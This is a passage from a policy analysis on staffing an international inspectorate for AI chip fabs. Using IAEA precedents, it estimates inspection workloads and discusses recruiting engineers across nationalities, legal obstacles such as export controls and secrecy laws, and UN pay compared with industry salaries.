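An agency has more control over how often it visits each site. The IAEA appears to have saved most of its inspectors' time by going less often to states where it has already concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. It also focuses on the materials and plants from which a state could make a weapon soonest. A chip agency could do the same by visiting the ten most advanced fabs every month and the other fifty twice a year. This would reduce the number of visits from 360 to 220 a year, and the number of inspectors from 85 to about 52. However, a secret batch could pass through one of the fifty fabs between visits, so the agency would have to rely on its cameras and wafer counters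 there.

Shorter trips would also reduce the number of inspectors needed. The IAEA has regional offices in Japan and Canada, and advanced fabs are more tightly clustered than nuclear sites. Inspectors who lived near the main clusters in East Asia might save a day of travel on each visit. If every visit took three days instead of four, the agency would need about 64 inspectors.

Keeping inspectors at fabs permanently takes many more people than visiting them. A fab runs day and night, so keeping one inspector there at all times takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, or about five people who each work 220 days. Sixty fabs would need 300 people for a single post at each, and one person cannot watch a whole fab. If three leading fabs had thirty inspectors each, as the Votkinsk missile factory did, they would need 90 people, slightly more than are needed to visit all sixty fabs in the example.

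### Why sampling chips is different

An earlier calculation of inspection numbers for AI covers only chips already in use. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that each AI chip occasionally save a record of the neural network it is training. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for the records. Shavit calculates how many chips they must sample to have a good chance of finding at least one used in a forbidden training run. Larger runs use more chips, so inspectors can detect them with a smaller sample.

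As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of a country's AI chips hold a record of a forbidden run. The chance that inspectors miss all of them in a random sample of *n* chips is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 10% at 230 chips. Random sampling is attractive because the required sample is almost the same size whether the country owns 100,000 chips or 10 million. If only 0.1% of the chips hold such a record, inspectors need to sample about 2,300.

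Sampling doesn't reduce the work in this way for fabs, because there are so few of them and a single one can do great harm. If one fab in sixty is making chips in secret, inspectors who choose fabs at random must visit 54 to have a 90% chance of even entering it, so they might as well visit all sixty. A sampled chip also contains a record of what it did, so inspectors can check it with the same short procedure each time. In a fab, they have to piece the record together from logs, masks and interviews, which is why the example allows twelve field days per visit. Finally, Shavit's method works only if nobody has a large stock of uncounted chips, and part of the fab inspectors' job would be to ensure this.

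Choosing visit dates at random is still useful. The IAEA expects better randomisation to make its own inspections more efficient. Suppose a fab needs three months to make a secret batch, and inspectors visit in six randomly chosen months of the year. The chance that no visit falls within those three months is 9%, or 25% with four visits. A fixed visit every two months would always fall within the three months, but a fab that knows the date can move the wafers or stop the work. Unannounced visits require inspectors to be free at short notice, so 51 field days each may be too many to expect.

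### How long it takes to build an inspectorate

Eleven new IAEA inspectors completed the agency's introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another eleven began it in March 2025. At eleven a year, a chip agency would need nearly eight years to reach 85 inspectors, even if nobody left.

If inspectors served seven-year terms, the inspectorate would never reach 85. The first class would leave as the eighth arrived, so the total would stop growing at 77. To keep 85 inspectors, the agency would have to replace about 12 of them every year.

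An agency could probably train more than one class of eleven a year. The IAEA already has its inspectors and mainly needs to replace those who leave. Eleven recruits a year would be too few even for that if all 275 inspectors left after seven years, because the IAEA would need 39 replacements a year. Either many inspectors must stay longer, or the IAEA must take in more recruits in other years. A chip agency that trained three classes of eleven a year could reach 85 inspectors in under three years if it had enough instructors and enough fabs willing to let recruits practise.

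The early years would be the hardest, especially if the agreement barred unmonitored fabs from making AI chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. A first class of eleven inspectors could provide 561 field days a year, enough for seven or eight fabs at the example's rate. If the agency sent them to the most advanced plants, they could cover most of the world's AI chip production. But the other fifty or so fabs would have to wait for inspectors, and their host governments would press the agency to accept fewer visits or less experienced inspectors.

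The IAEA grew slowly, adding 226 safeguards staff of all kinds in the ten years after 1969. A chip agency with 85 inspectors might need 260 staff in total. To reach full strength within three years, it would have to hire about nine or ten specialists a year from fabs and equipment makers, and then about four a year to replace those whose terms had ended.

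## Finding fab engineers while balancing nationalities

An agency would need only nine or ten specialists a year from an industry with hundreds of thousands of employees, but most of those employees have never worked on an advanced scanner, and secrecy laws or contracts still bind many of the others after they change jobs. Nationality narrows the choice further. If the agency hired the best engineers it could find regardless of nationality, most of its specialists would be Taiwanese, South Korean, American, Japanese or Dutch, and China would have little reason to trust what they reported.

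### Competence first, then geography

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, puts competence ahead of nationality. The "paramount consideration" in recruitment is hiring people with "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity". Subject to that, the agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". Nationality may therefore decide between two qualified candidates, but it shouldn't get an unqualified person hired.

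Of the two lesser considerations, regard for contributions favours the few countries that pay most of the budget, while a wide geographical basis favours the many that pay little. To decide which regions have too few staff, the IAEA compares each region's staff with its share of contributions to the regular budget. By that measure, only two regions were short in June 2025, the Far East by 52 professional staff and North America by 31, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Western Europeans held a third of the posts.

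Most of the world's advanced fabs are in those two regions. The table shows how many professionals the IAEA had from the places that matter most to chipmaking.

| Nationality | IAEA professional staff, June 2025 | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | Intel, Micron |
| China | 39 | SMIC |
| Japan | 21 | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon |
| South Korea | 17 | Samsung, SK Hynix |
| Netherlands | 8 | ASML |
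| Taiwan | no entry | TSMC |

Together these nationalities made up 183 of 1,136 staff, or 16%. France had 69, and Austria, where the IAEA is based, had 62. A chip agency with the IAEA's mix of nationalities would have to recruit most of its staff from countries with few or no advanced fabs.

Taiwan has no entry because it is not a member of the IAEA, although the agency's inspectors work there. A chip agency inside the United Nations system would probably also exclude Taiwanese engineers, who run most of the world's best fabs. Its charter could prevent this by allowing the agency to hire qualified people of any citizenship. Beijing would object, but it has accepted compromises over Taiwan's status before. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China.

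These staff figures cover every department of the IAEA. The IAEA's *Training the Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006) counted some 70 nationalities among 250 inspectors. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) reports that the safeguards department's staff of about 870 came from nearly 100 countries. If an inspectorate of 85 had 70 nationalities, most inspectors would be the only one from their country, and the agency could not replace them with a compatriot if they fell sick or left. Even the much larger IAEA secretariat had no regular professional staff from 72 of its 180 member states in 2025.

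The IAEA has plenty of applicants. It received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy in the two years to June 2025. At the end of that period, 199 of its 1,335 posts were empty, but the agency attributes the rise in vacancies to budget constraints. The number of applicants probably varies widely between jobs. Few people were probably qualified for the enrichment analyst's post that the IAEA had to re-open, and a chip agency's specialist posts would be more like that one than the average post.

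Active recruiting may help balance nationalities. IAEA recruiters held missions, in person or online, in 15 member states over those two years, including China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Selection panels recommended 131 candidates from unrepresented or under-represented states, and 41.2% of them (about 54) received offers. In the previous two years, panels recommended 109 such candidates, and 21.1% (about 23) received offers. The missions could explain some of the increase, but so could managers deciding to give more weight to nationality.

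### Trainees and junior posts

The IAEA also tries to train candidates from countries that have few. Its traineeship has taken 191 people from 75 states since 1983, fewer than five a year. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards training* page, it is for young graduates, particularly from states with little or no nuclear industry, and they can then work for the agency or for their own regulator. Of the eight trainees in 2024, four came from African countries and the others from Thailand, the Philippines, Kuwait and Jordan.

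The IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) offers up to nine places for about eight months from February 2027. A government must nominate each candidate, who needs a degree in science or engineering and preferably two years of work or graduate study. The selection committee favours candidates from countries that have few IAEA staff or a small or growing nuclear industry. Trainees receive a higher first payment and then about €2,050 a month, and the IAEA asks them not to bring their families to Vienna. The IAEA does not promise them a job afterwards, but they can compete for vacancies like anyone else.

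A similar programme would give a chip agency candidates from countries that have no fabs. They would make useful generalists, but eight months of lectures and site visits cannot replace years of running a production line. The programme would also fill posts slowly. If a third of the 85 inspectors in the earlier example were specialists, the agency would need about 57 generalists. At nine trainees a year, finding them all this way would take more than six years, even if every trainee passed and stayed.

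In 2024 the IAEA's safeguards department started a second scheme, TechTrack, for technical staff at the two lowest professional grades. It is looking for donors to pay for up to 20 posts, and people of over 100 nationalities have applied. TechTrack gives recruits a real job, which probably appeals more to an engineer who already has one. But the money comes from outside the regular budget, so the IAEA can fill only the posts that a government chooses to fund.

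Sixteen member states, including China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, also have agreements with the IAEA to fund their own nationals as junior professional officers, and funded 57 in the two years to June 2025. This arrangement suits chipmaking countries, which are rich enough to pay and whose nationals the IAEA is short of. A chip agency could use government-funded posts to recruit young engineers from those countries and traineeships to recruit people from everywhere else. Neither scheme would supply people who can judge whether a scanner's repair record makes sense.

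### Where the experienced engineers are

TSMC has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* lists 85,100 employees for Intel and 53,000 for Micron, an American maker of memory chips. ASML has over 44,000, according to Astatine's *ASML*, a company profile on a University of Twente website. The remaining figures in the table are approximate and date from around the end of 2024.

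| Company | Employees | Main locations | Scanners its engineers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | over 90,000 | Taiwan; also the US, Japan and China | EUV and DUV |
| Intel | 85,100 | US, Ireland, Israel | EUV and DUV |
| Samsung, chip division | over 70,000 | South Korea; also the US and China | EUV and DUV |
| Micron | 53,000 | US, Taiwan, Japan, Singapore | EUV and DUV |
| ASML | over 44,000 | Netherlands, US, East Asia | Makes both |
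| SK Hynix | over 30,000 | South Korea, China | EUV and DUV |
| SMIC | about 20,000 | China | DUV |
| Tokyo Electron | about 20,000 | Japan; service staff near customers | Makes the machines that coat and develop wafers beside the scanner |

The total is over 400,000 people, but it includes accountants, programmers and salespeople. Many of the engineers work on older lines or on something other than lithography. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese makers of DUV scanners, are not in the table because most of their employees make cameras, printers and other products.

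ASML employs people of 143 nationalities, while the IAEA's regular professional staff come from 108 member states. An agency looking for a Brazilian or an Egyptian who understands EUV might therefore find one at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, though that person would more likely be a designer than a field service engineer. ASML has offices near its customers' fabs, including three in Taiwan, three in China, one in South Korea and five in the United States, and it hires many of its service staff locally. So the engineers who have spent years repairing EUV machines in working fabs are probably less varied in nationality than ASML's staff as a whole.

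There are probably enough field service engineers to recruit from. Customer support probably accounts for a fifth to a quarter of ASML's staff, or around 10,000 people. If 4,000 of them know EUV machines and 4% of those leave in an ordinary year, 160 become available. An agency that filled nine or ten specialist posts a year, split equally between process engineers and field service engineers, would need about five. All these numbers are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for the pool to be too small. Finding five who are also acceptable to governments, free to talk about their work and willing to travel for a living would be harder.

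The companies would be reluctant to release these engineers. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, forecast that the US chip industry would be short of 67,000 technicians, engineers and computer scientists by 2030. AI can now do much of the programming and some of the design work covered by that forecast, but it cannot replace a mirror or find a leak in a vacuum chamber. In early 2026 ASML planned a net cut of about 1,700 jobs while expecting growth in manufacturing, customer support and sales, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). Field service engineers seem likely to remain scarce even when the company has too many people elsewhere.

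### Laws that follow the engineer

Some of these engineers could break American export rules by working as inspectors. Since October 2022, a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in the United States) has needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at a fab in China, even if no American equipment is involved. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later, the US Commerce Department exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, but this would not cover inspectors employed by an international agency, because it is not a company.

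An American inspector who counts wafers is probably not supporting chip production. A specialist's questions are a greater risk, because if a process engineer asks why a wafer skipped an etching step, the host's engineers learn something about how other fabs do the same job.

Another American rule would interfere with training. If somebody in the United States explains controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. An instructor in New York State who taught a Chinese recruit in detail how an EUV scanner works would probably need a licence. The Chinese recruits the agency would most want for balance would therefore be the hardest to train.

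South Korea and Taiwan rely more on criminal law. South Korea lists advanced memory processes among its national core technologies, and anyone who illegally takes such a technology abroad for use there faces at least three years in prison. Under a 2022 law, Korean chipmakers can also sign agreements with designated experts that restrict moves to foreign competitors, and can ask the government for those experts' travel records.

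In Taiwan, stealing a listed core technology for China or another hostile power carries five to twelve years in prison. The list includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below. Some engineers whose work has received substantial public funding also need permission to visit mainland China, so a Taiwanese specialist might need Taipei's approval before inspecting a fab in Shanghai. In August 2025, prosecutors used these laws to charge three people over the secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, including one who had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron.

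In China, people who have handled state secrets need approval to go abroad, and the restriction can last for some time after they leave the job. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without permission. An inspectorate is arguably neither, but a Chinese inspector would want clear legal assurance before carrying notes from a Shanghai fab to headquarters.

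Non-compete clauses bar employees from joining a rival for a set time after they leave. Taiwan and mainland China limit this period to two years and require the employer to pay compensation for it. California courts generally refuse to enforce these clauses. An inspection agency makes no chips or scanners, so most non-compete clauses probably wouldn't apply to it, although a worried employer could still delay an appointment by going to court. Confidentiality duties are more serious because they usually have no end date.

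A treaty could deal with non-competes in one sentence declaring that the agency does not compete with any chip company. Confidentiality is much harder to deal with. In the scanner example, the process engineer finds a rework rate of 4% believable because they have seen the rates at a previous employer, which regards those rates as trade secrets. So the agency would be hiring specialists largely for knowledge that the law forbids them to share.

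The best solution is probably a narrow exception that lets specialists use what they remember to judge whether a declaration is plausible, but not hand over documents, recipes or their former employer's figures. South Korea and Taiwan would have to write this exception into their criminal law, because an employer's consent may not bind a prosecutor. The exception would also have to last beyond the inspector's contract, because few Korean engineers would take the job if a prosecutor in Seoul could prosecute them after they came home.

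The United States could probably change its export rules without new legislation. The rules already contain an exception for equipment sent to the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for official inspections, and the Commerce Department could add one for the chip agency's inspectors and instructors. China would have to promise exit permits and let its nationals report what they find in Chinese fabs. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, but it could pass the necessary law on its own.

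These exceptions would create a risk that knowledge leaks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips. Governments that have lost knowledge through departing employees will want to know exactly who receives an exception, so they are more likely to accept a short list of named inspectors than a general right to share knowledge with the agency.

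### Six sources of recruits

An agency can recruit engineers from outside the production lines of TSMC and Samsung, and the table compares six such sources. Its judgements about each group's knowledge are estimates, and it lists the nationalities most likely to be common in each group.

| Source | How current the knowledge is | Nationalities it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Two to ten years old | Japanese, American, Dutch, Taiwanese |
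| Laid-off staff | Current when they leave | American, Irish, Israeli, Dutch |
| Research fabs | Ahead of factories on methods, weaker on routine production | Belgian, American and many others |
| Makers of older chips | Current for DUV, none for EUV | German, French, Italian, Singaporean, Malaysian, Chinese |
| Refurbishers of used machines | Good for older DUV machines, none for EUV | South Korean, Japanese, Taiwanese, American |
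| Universities | Current in theory, little practice | Almost any |

Retirees have the longest experience, and hiring them doesn't take staff from any employer, but their knowledge goes out of date. In late 2025, TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, which uses a new kind of transistor whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. An engineer who retired in 2023 has probably never run such a process in volume. But that engineer still knows what happens in a fab when a machine breaks down, what a shift manager writes in the log and which excuses are common, and these things change more slowly than transistor designs.

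Older engineers can also learn newer processes. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, hired many veterans of Japan's earlier chip industry and sent about 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn the process from IBM. An inspectorate could arrange similar training for a few dozen people, and it could be shorter because inspectors would need to understand the process but not run it.

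UN organisations normally retire staff at 65, so someone who retires from a fab at 60 could serve for five years at most. The work also involves travel and long hours in a cleanroom suit. Retirees who don't want that could consult from headquarters or help define the model fab. The IAEA had 280 consultants on its regular budget in June 2025, which fits the instruction in Article VII to keep permanent staff to a minimum.

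People who have just lost their jobs have fresher knowledge. Intel's headcount fell from 108,900 at the end of 2024 to the 85,100 that Stock Analysis lists. Some of the drop comes from selling parts of the business, but Intel also laid off thousands of people, including staff at fabs with EUV machines. The cuts at ASML are less useful to an inspectorate because the people who leave would more often be managers than people who repair scanners. ASML is removing some leadership posts and moving most engineers to particular products.

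Layoffs come in waves, and an agency that opens during a boom would find few good engineers without work. However, the agreement could itself put process engineers out of work just as the agency was hiring if, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, it stopped or capped the production of AI chips. Companies would try to fill the idle lines with phone chips and other permitted products, so the agency shouldn't count on these layoffs, but it should be ready to make offers in the week the agreement takes effect.

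Research fabs develop processes that factories will use years later. Imec, in Leuven, Belgium, and the Albany NanoTech Complex both have EUV machines, and chipmakers and toolmakers send engineers to work there. Imec's own staff come from dozens of countries. Engineers at research fabs often know more about new methods than factory engineers do, but they process far fewer wafers. They might immediately recognise an unusual sequence of steps but have little idea how many hours a month a scanner is out of order in a busy factory. Research fabs would therefore be a good source of process specialists, whom the agency should pair with people from production.

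A much larger group works for the makers of older chips. Companies such as Infineon, STMicroelectronics, GlobalFoundries and UMC make chips for cars, power supplies and industrial machines, with fabs in Germany, Austria, France, Italy, Singapore, Taiwan and elsewhere. Their engineers use DUV scanners every day. They deal with rework, test wafers, masks and repair logs much as TSMC engineers do, although the dimensions are larger and the tolerances looser. They would be strong generalists from the first month and could become specialists for fabs that have no EUV machines. Hiring from these companies is also the easiest way to recruit Europeans, whom a chip agency would need if it wanted to seem less dominated by the leading chip powers.

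Recruiters could easily overlook refurbishers, who buy used scanners and other machines, replace worn parts, test the machines and sell them to other fabs. Probably few of them have worked on EUV machines, because ASML and export controls keep those out of the open market. But they know what a scanner looks like after somebody has dismantled, moved and rebuilt it, which parts carry serial numbers, and which of those numbers a seller can change. If a fab declares a DUV scanner scrapped but moves it to another building, a refurbisher may be better at finding the signs than an engineer who has only worked on new machines. The agency might need only two or three refurbishers, partly to teach the generalists.

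Universities can supply candidates of almost any nationality, including people from countries with no chip industry who studied abroad. A doctoral student in lithography may understand a scanner's optics better than the technician who repairs it. But hardly any universities have an EUV scanner, and a graduate who has worked only in a teaching cleanroom has never had to explain production problems to a manager. Graduates are best suited to junior posts and to headquarters jobs comparing logs, declarations and satellite images.

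### Balancing the whole inspectorate

Dividing inspectors into specialists and generalists makes it easier to balance nationalities, because the agency can hire specialists wherever the experience is and use the generalist posts to widen the mix. Suppose 28 of the 85 inspectors are specialists and no nationality may hold more than 15% of the posts, or 12 people. The agency could hire five American specialists and eight Chinese specialists with DUV experience, then add seven American and four Chinese generalists. The other 15 specialists could come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the rest of Europe. The agency could then fill the remaining 46 generalist posts with people from anywhere else, without lowering the standard for specialists.

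Including the eight Chinese specialists would be a concession to China, but they would also be useful inspectors. Chinese fabs have had to get more out of DUV machines than anyone else, so engineers from SMIC would know what a DUV line can produce and would be hard to mislead about a similar line in another country. They would be less useful at a fab in Taiwan or Arizona that depends on EUV, at least until they had trained on EUV machines, which would require the United States and the Netherlands to relax their export controls.

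Balancing nationalities across the whole inspectorate would not ensure balance in the most important decisions, because specialists would make them. If all the EUV specialists come from Taiwan, the United States and its allies, one side's engineers will be judging their own industry in every doubtful case at an EUV fab. The agency could have a second specialist of another nationality review each of these judgements at headquarters, using the same logs. But that works only if the logs can leave the fab, and until there are Chinese specialists who know EUV, the second specialist would come from the same side as the first.

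## Setting pay and contracts against industry salaries

Inspectors on UN pay owe no income tax, so for most fab engineers an inspection agency can come closer to matching industry salaries than it might seem. Losing unvested shares, a permanent job and perhaps a partner's income may matter more to an engineer than the difference in salary.

### How the UN sets an inspector's pay

The IAEA uses the common UN pay scale, which the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) publishes. Professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, each with thirteen steps that staff move up with length of service. The IAEA recruits most new inspectors at P-3. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff* page, P-4 requires seven years of relevant experience and P-5 requires ten, and both require an advanced degree.

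The degree rule suits process engineers, many of whom have a master's or a doctorate. Field service engineers often come from technical colleges or the armed forces, so one with fifteen years of experience on EUV machines could be ineligible for a P-4 post for lack of a degree. The IAEA already lets candidates for senior inspector substitute a bachelor's degree and two more years of experience for the advanced degree. A chip agency could go further and accept experience alone.

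An inspector's pay has two main parts. The net base salary is the same everywhere, and the post adjustment raises it by a percentage, called the multiplier, that depends on the city. The aim is to give staff the same purchasing power as colleagues in New York. The formula is

net pay = net base salary × (1 + multiplier ÷ 100).

The table applies it to Vienna, using the 2026 base salaries from the ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*. The multiplier of 54.2 and the exchange rate of €0.854 to the dollar come from the ICSC's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026), in force from May.

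| Grade and step | Net base salary | Post adjustment | Net pay | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-3, step I | $71,335 | $38,664 | $109,999 | €93,900 |
| P-3, step VI | $79,997 | $43,358 | $123,355 | €105,300 |
| P-4, step I | $86,027 | $46,627 | $132,654 | €113,300 |
| P-4, step VI | $95,384 | $51,698 | $147,082 | €125,600 |

A recruit would normally start at step I and reach step VI after about five years. A P-4 inspector at step VI would earn about $142,000 in The Hague, $139,000 in Tokyo and $136,000 in Seoul, so placing inspectors near the fabs would slightly reduce the salary bill.

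These amounts are free of income tax. The United States does tax its citizens on them, but UN organisations normally refund the tax. Staff with a dependent spouse receive 6% more. The IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff* also lists an education grant for each child at school or university, a trip home every two years, moving costs, and a subsidy for up to seven years for newcomers with unusually high rents.

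Staff pay 7.9% of a notional gross salary into the UN pension fund, and the IAEA pays in twice as much. *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations* (Pagan, 2026) puts the contribution of a P-4 at step VI at $1,414 a month, or about $17,000 a year, so the agency's share would be about $34,000. However, anyone who leaves within five years gets back only their own contributions, with 3.25% interest. The IAEA's first contract usually lasts three years, so an engineer who leaves after one contract earns no UN pension. A chip agency could avoid this by offering specialists five-year contracts from the start.

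This system does not adjust pay to match chip-industry salaries. According to the ITCILO, a UN training centre in Turin, the ICSC sets base pay by reference to the salaries of US federal civil servants. A rise in the base scale may not increase what staff earn overall, because the ICSC cuts the post adjustment to match. The starting base salary advertised for P-3 inspectors at the IAEA rose 11% between a 2024 notice and the 2026 notice *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, but base and post adjustment together rose only 4%, from $102,465 to $106,717.

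The ICSC agreed on changes to the whole package in July 2026, and they would take effect a year later if the UN General Assembly approves them, according to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026). FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, had warned that cutting the margin by which UN pay exceeds American federal pay would make recruitment harder.

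### What fab engineers take home

Average pay at ASML works out at about €153,000 per employee in 2025, based on the chief executive's €7.02 million, which was 46 times the average. This figure covers staff worldwide and probably includes the company's pension and social-security costs, so a typical Dutch engineer earns less. ASML's *Compensation and benefits* page lists a thirteenth month's salary, a holiday allowance of 8% and profit sharing. An engineer on €6,000 a month would therefore make about €84,000 a year before profit sharing. In Taiwan, average pay at TSMC has reached $136,000, according to TaiwanPlus.

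South Korean pay varies most, because bonuses follow profits. Under a 2025 agreement with its union, SK Hynix pays employees bonuses totaling 10% of its operating profit. With the 2025 profit of about ₩47 trillion, the average bonus would be about ₩140 million ($94,000), although the company pays part of it later. A profit of ₩100 trillion would raise the average to about ₩300 million ($200,000).

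The next table compares these figures after income tax and state social contributions but before company pension contributions, as the UN figures are also before pension contributions. The American salaries and the South Korean pay before profit sharing (₩110 million) are estimates for mid-career engineers, except where the table specifies a senior engineer. Tax rates are approximate and assume a single person, living in Arizona for the American rows.

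| Engineer | Pay with bonuses and shares | Tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, field service | $115,000 | 24% | $87,000 |
| Netherlands, ASML average | €153,000 | 43% | $102,000 |
| US, process | $150,000 | 26% | $110,000 |
| South Korea, SK Hynix, 2025 profit | ₩250 million | 34% | $111,000 |
| Taiwan, TSMC average | $136,000 | 18% | $112,000 |
| South Korea, SK Hynix, ₩100 trillion profit | ₩410 million | 39% | $168,000 |
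| US, senior specialist with shares | $250,000 | 29% | $177,000 |

A newly recruited P-4 in Vienna, on about $133,000, would take home more than any of the first five engineers. Even a new P-3 would roughly match them. Adjusting for living costs doesn't change the comparison much, because by the ICSC's multipliers Seoul is about 7% cheaper than Vienna and the Netherlands about 4% cheaper.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a much wider gap. They put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. They are writing about AI inspection in general, and an agency that had to examine AI models would need to compete for those engineers. A fab inspector needs to know how a scanner behaves, and field service engineers, who have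 that knowledge, are not paid $3 million. The comparison also uses tax-free salaries for inspectors and pre-tax salaries for engineers. In California, $500,000 leaves about $290,000 after tax, roughly twice the pay of a P-4 at step VI.

For fab engineers who become a P-4, the change in pay ranges from a gain of about $46,000 a year for the American field service engineer to a loss of about $44,000, or about a third of a new P-4's pay, for the senior American specialist. Those who would lose pay are the most experienced specialists, whom the agency would most want for doubtful cases, and memory engineers in boom years.

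A household may lose money even if the new job pays more. Suppose an ASML engineer on the company's average pay has a partner who earns €40,000 ($47,000) after tax and cannot find work in Vienna. The engineer gains $31,000 in pay and $8,000 in spouse allowance, but the couple loses the partner's $47,000. Companies also pay people to stay. In July 2026 ASML promised each employee €20,000 in shares for staying until at least the start of 2030, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML staff get €20,000 in shares if they stay until 2030* (2026). IAEA service is also normally limited to seven years, after which an inspector of 45 has to find another employer.

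### Paying above the scale

The most direct remedy is to pay specialists more than the normal scale allows, as several public bodies already do. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised senior technical posts at £145,000, made up of £68,770 in ordinary civil-service salary and a £76,230 allowance for technical talent. In 2021 the US Department of Homeland Security opened a separate pay system for cybersecurity staff that pays up to $255,800, or more in exceptional cases. Hiring under it still started slowly, so a high salary may not help much if the selection process is long.

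A financial regulator is a closer parallel, because its examiners inspect firms that would like to hire them. The Government Accountability Office found that more than 1,000 people, about a third of the staff, left the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1998 and 2000. Congress then let the commission set salaries outside the federal pay scale. Turnover later fell, although the end of the stock-market boom would probably have reduced it anyway.

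The cost of a 50% supplement depends on which specialists receive it. For all 28 specialists in the earlier example, at P-4 step VI, it would be

28 × $147,082 × 0.5 = $2.06 million a year, or about €1.76 million.

That is 1.1% of the IAEA's €162 million regular safeguards budget in 2023, and about 3% of the €57 million a year estimated for a chip agency. Even if the 57 generalists also received 50%, calculated on a P-3 salary at step VI, the total would be only €4.8 million.

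The objections are therefore less about cost than about fairness. A generalist who travels to the same fabs and works in the same cleanrooms for two-thirds of the pay may resent the difference. Governments that pay their own inspectors on ordinary scales will ask why fab engineers deserve more, and other UN agencies will expect the same supplement for their own scarce experts. Nationality makes this worse, because the supplement would go largely to citizens of the few rich countries that would supply most of the specialists.

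A 50% supplement is also more than most recruits would need. It would give a P-4 at step VI about $221,000 after tax, equivalent to an American salary of about $320,000. Since 2016, UN rules have allowed a smaller recruitment incentive for experts in highly specialised fields if an organisation cannot otherwise find qualified people. The incentive can be up to 25% of net base salary for each year of the contract. For a new P-4 the maximum is $21,500 a year, which would make up for about half of the senior American's loss and more than all of the household's loss in the ASML example.

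An agency could pay part of this as a lump sum when a recruit completes the contract, much as ASML does with its shares. It could also compensate recruits for shares they forfeit. If half of the 28 specialists came from ASML and each lost €20,000 in shares, the agency would pay a one-time total of €280,000.

### Borrowing engineers from governments and companies

A government can also lend the agency an expert. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts* page describes how this works for Americans at the IAEA. The IAEA requests someone with a skill that its staff lack, for a defined task that its budget cannot cover. The laboratory's project office, which recruits for an American support programme, evaluates applicants and submits those it approves to the IAEA. The IAEA then interviews them and makes the offer. The contract generally lasts two years. Soon after arriving, the expert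 agrees a detailed work plan with a supervisor and reports on progress every quarter.

Who pays depends on the type of arrangement. Under the most common, type A, the expert receives an IAEA contract with nearly all the benefits and legal immunities of ordinary staff, and the American programme reimburses the agency. Under type B, a government or an organisation in the expert's country pays the expert directly, while type C splits the cost.

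Type A saves the agency money but doesn't close a pay gap, since the expert is on an IAEA contract like everyone else. Type B can close it, because a field service engineer could stay on ASML's payroll, keep accumulating shares and pension, and return to the same job after two years. At ASML's average cost per employee, ten such engineers would cost their sponsor about €1.5 million a year. But they would be judging ASML's customers while ASML paid them, and this conflict of interest makes type B the hardest to justify for inspectors.

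Cost-free experts at the IAEA mostly work in the support divisions instead of inspecting. The posts that Brookhaven National Laboratory listed in 2026 included a data management engineer, an equipment specialist and an AI engineer. A chip agency could likewise use borrowed engineers to write the ranges for the model fab, design a wafer counter or train the generalists, and leave the visits to its own employees. It should not depend on borrowed engineers for permanent work, because a government can stop paying them when its priorities change.

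### Short contracts and an on-call roster

Some engineers would work for the agency a few weeks a year but would never move to Vienna. The IAEA offers assignments of one month to just under a year, and it hires consultants for single tasks. The UN commission that inspected Iraq for banned weapons in 2002 and 2003 had a roster of more than 300 trained people whom it could call up from their normal jobs.

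The example agency needs 1,440 specialist field days a year. If each engineer on a roster gave 20 days, the roster would need 72 people. They would bring current knowledge and keep their careers, and the agency could choose someone who knew the exact type of machine. But the agency would have to train, insure and entrust secrets to 72 people instead of 28, and each would make only about five visits a year. Most would still be working for a chipmaker or a toolmaker, unless the agency restricted the roster to retirees, academics and people from firms with no stake in advanced chips.

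Normal consultancy rates are too low for this work. The IAEA's *Consultant* notice for a coordinator of its safeguards traineeship offered at most €320 a day, and the consultant had to arrange their own health cover and pension. ASML's average cost per employee is about €695 per working day, assuming 220 working days a year. Paying the roster €1,000 a day would cost €1.44 million for all 1,440 days, compared with about €3.5 million in net salaries for 28 specialists at P-4 step VI. This comparison overstates the roster's savings, because salaried specialists spend about three-quarters of their time on other work, such as studying logs and plans.

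Speed is another argument for a roster. The IAEA takes six to nine months on average to fill a vacancy after applications close, and a good engineer may have accepted another offer by then. An engineer already on the roster could start inspecting while the agency processes their application for a permanent post.

### Hiring late in a career

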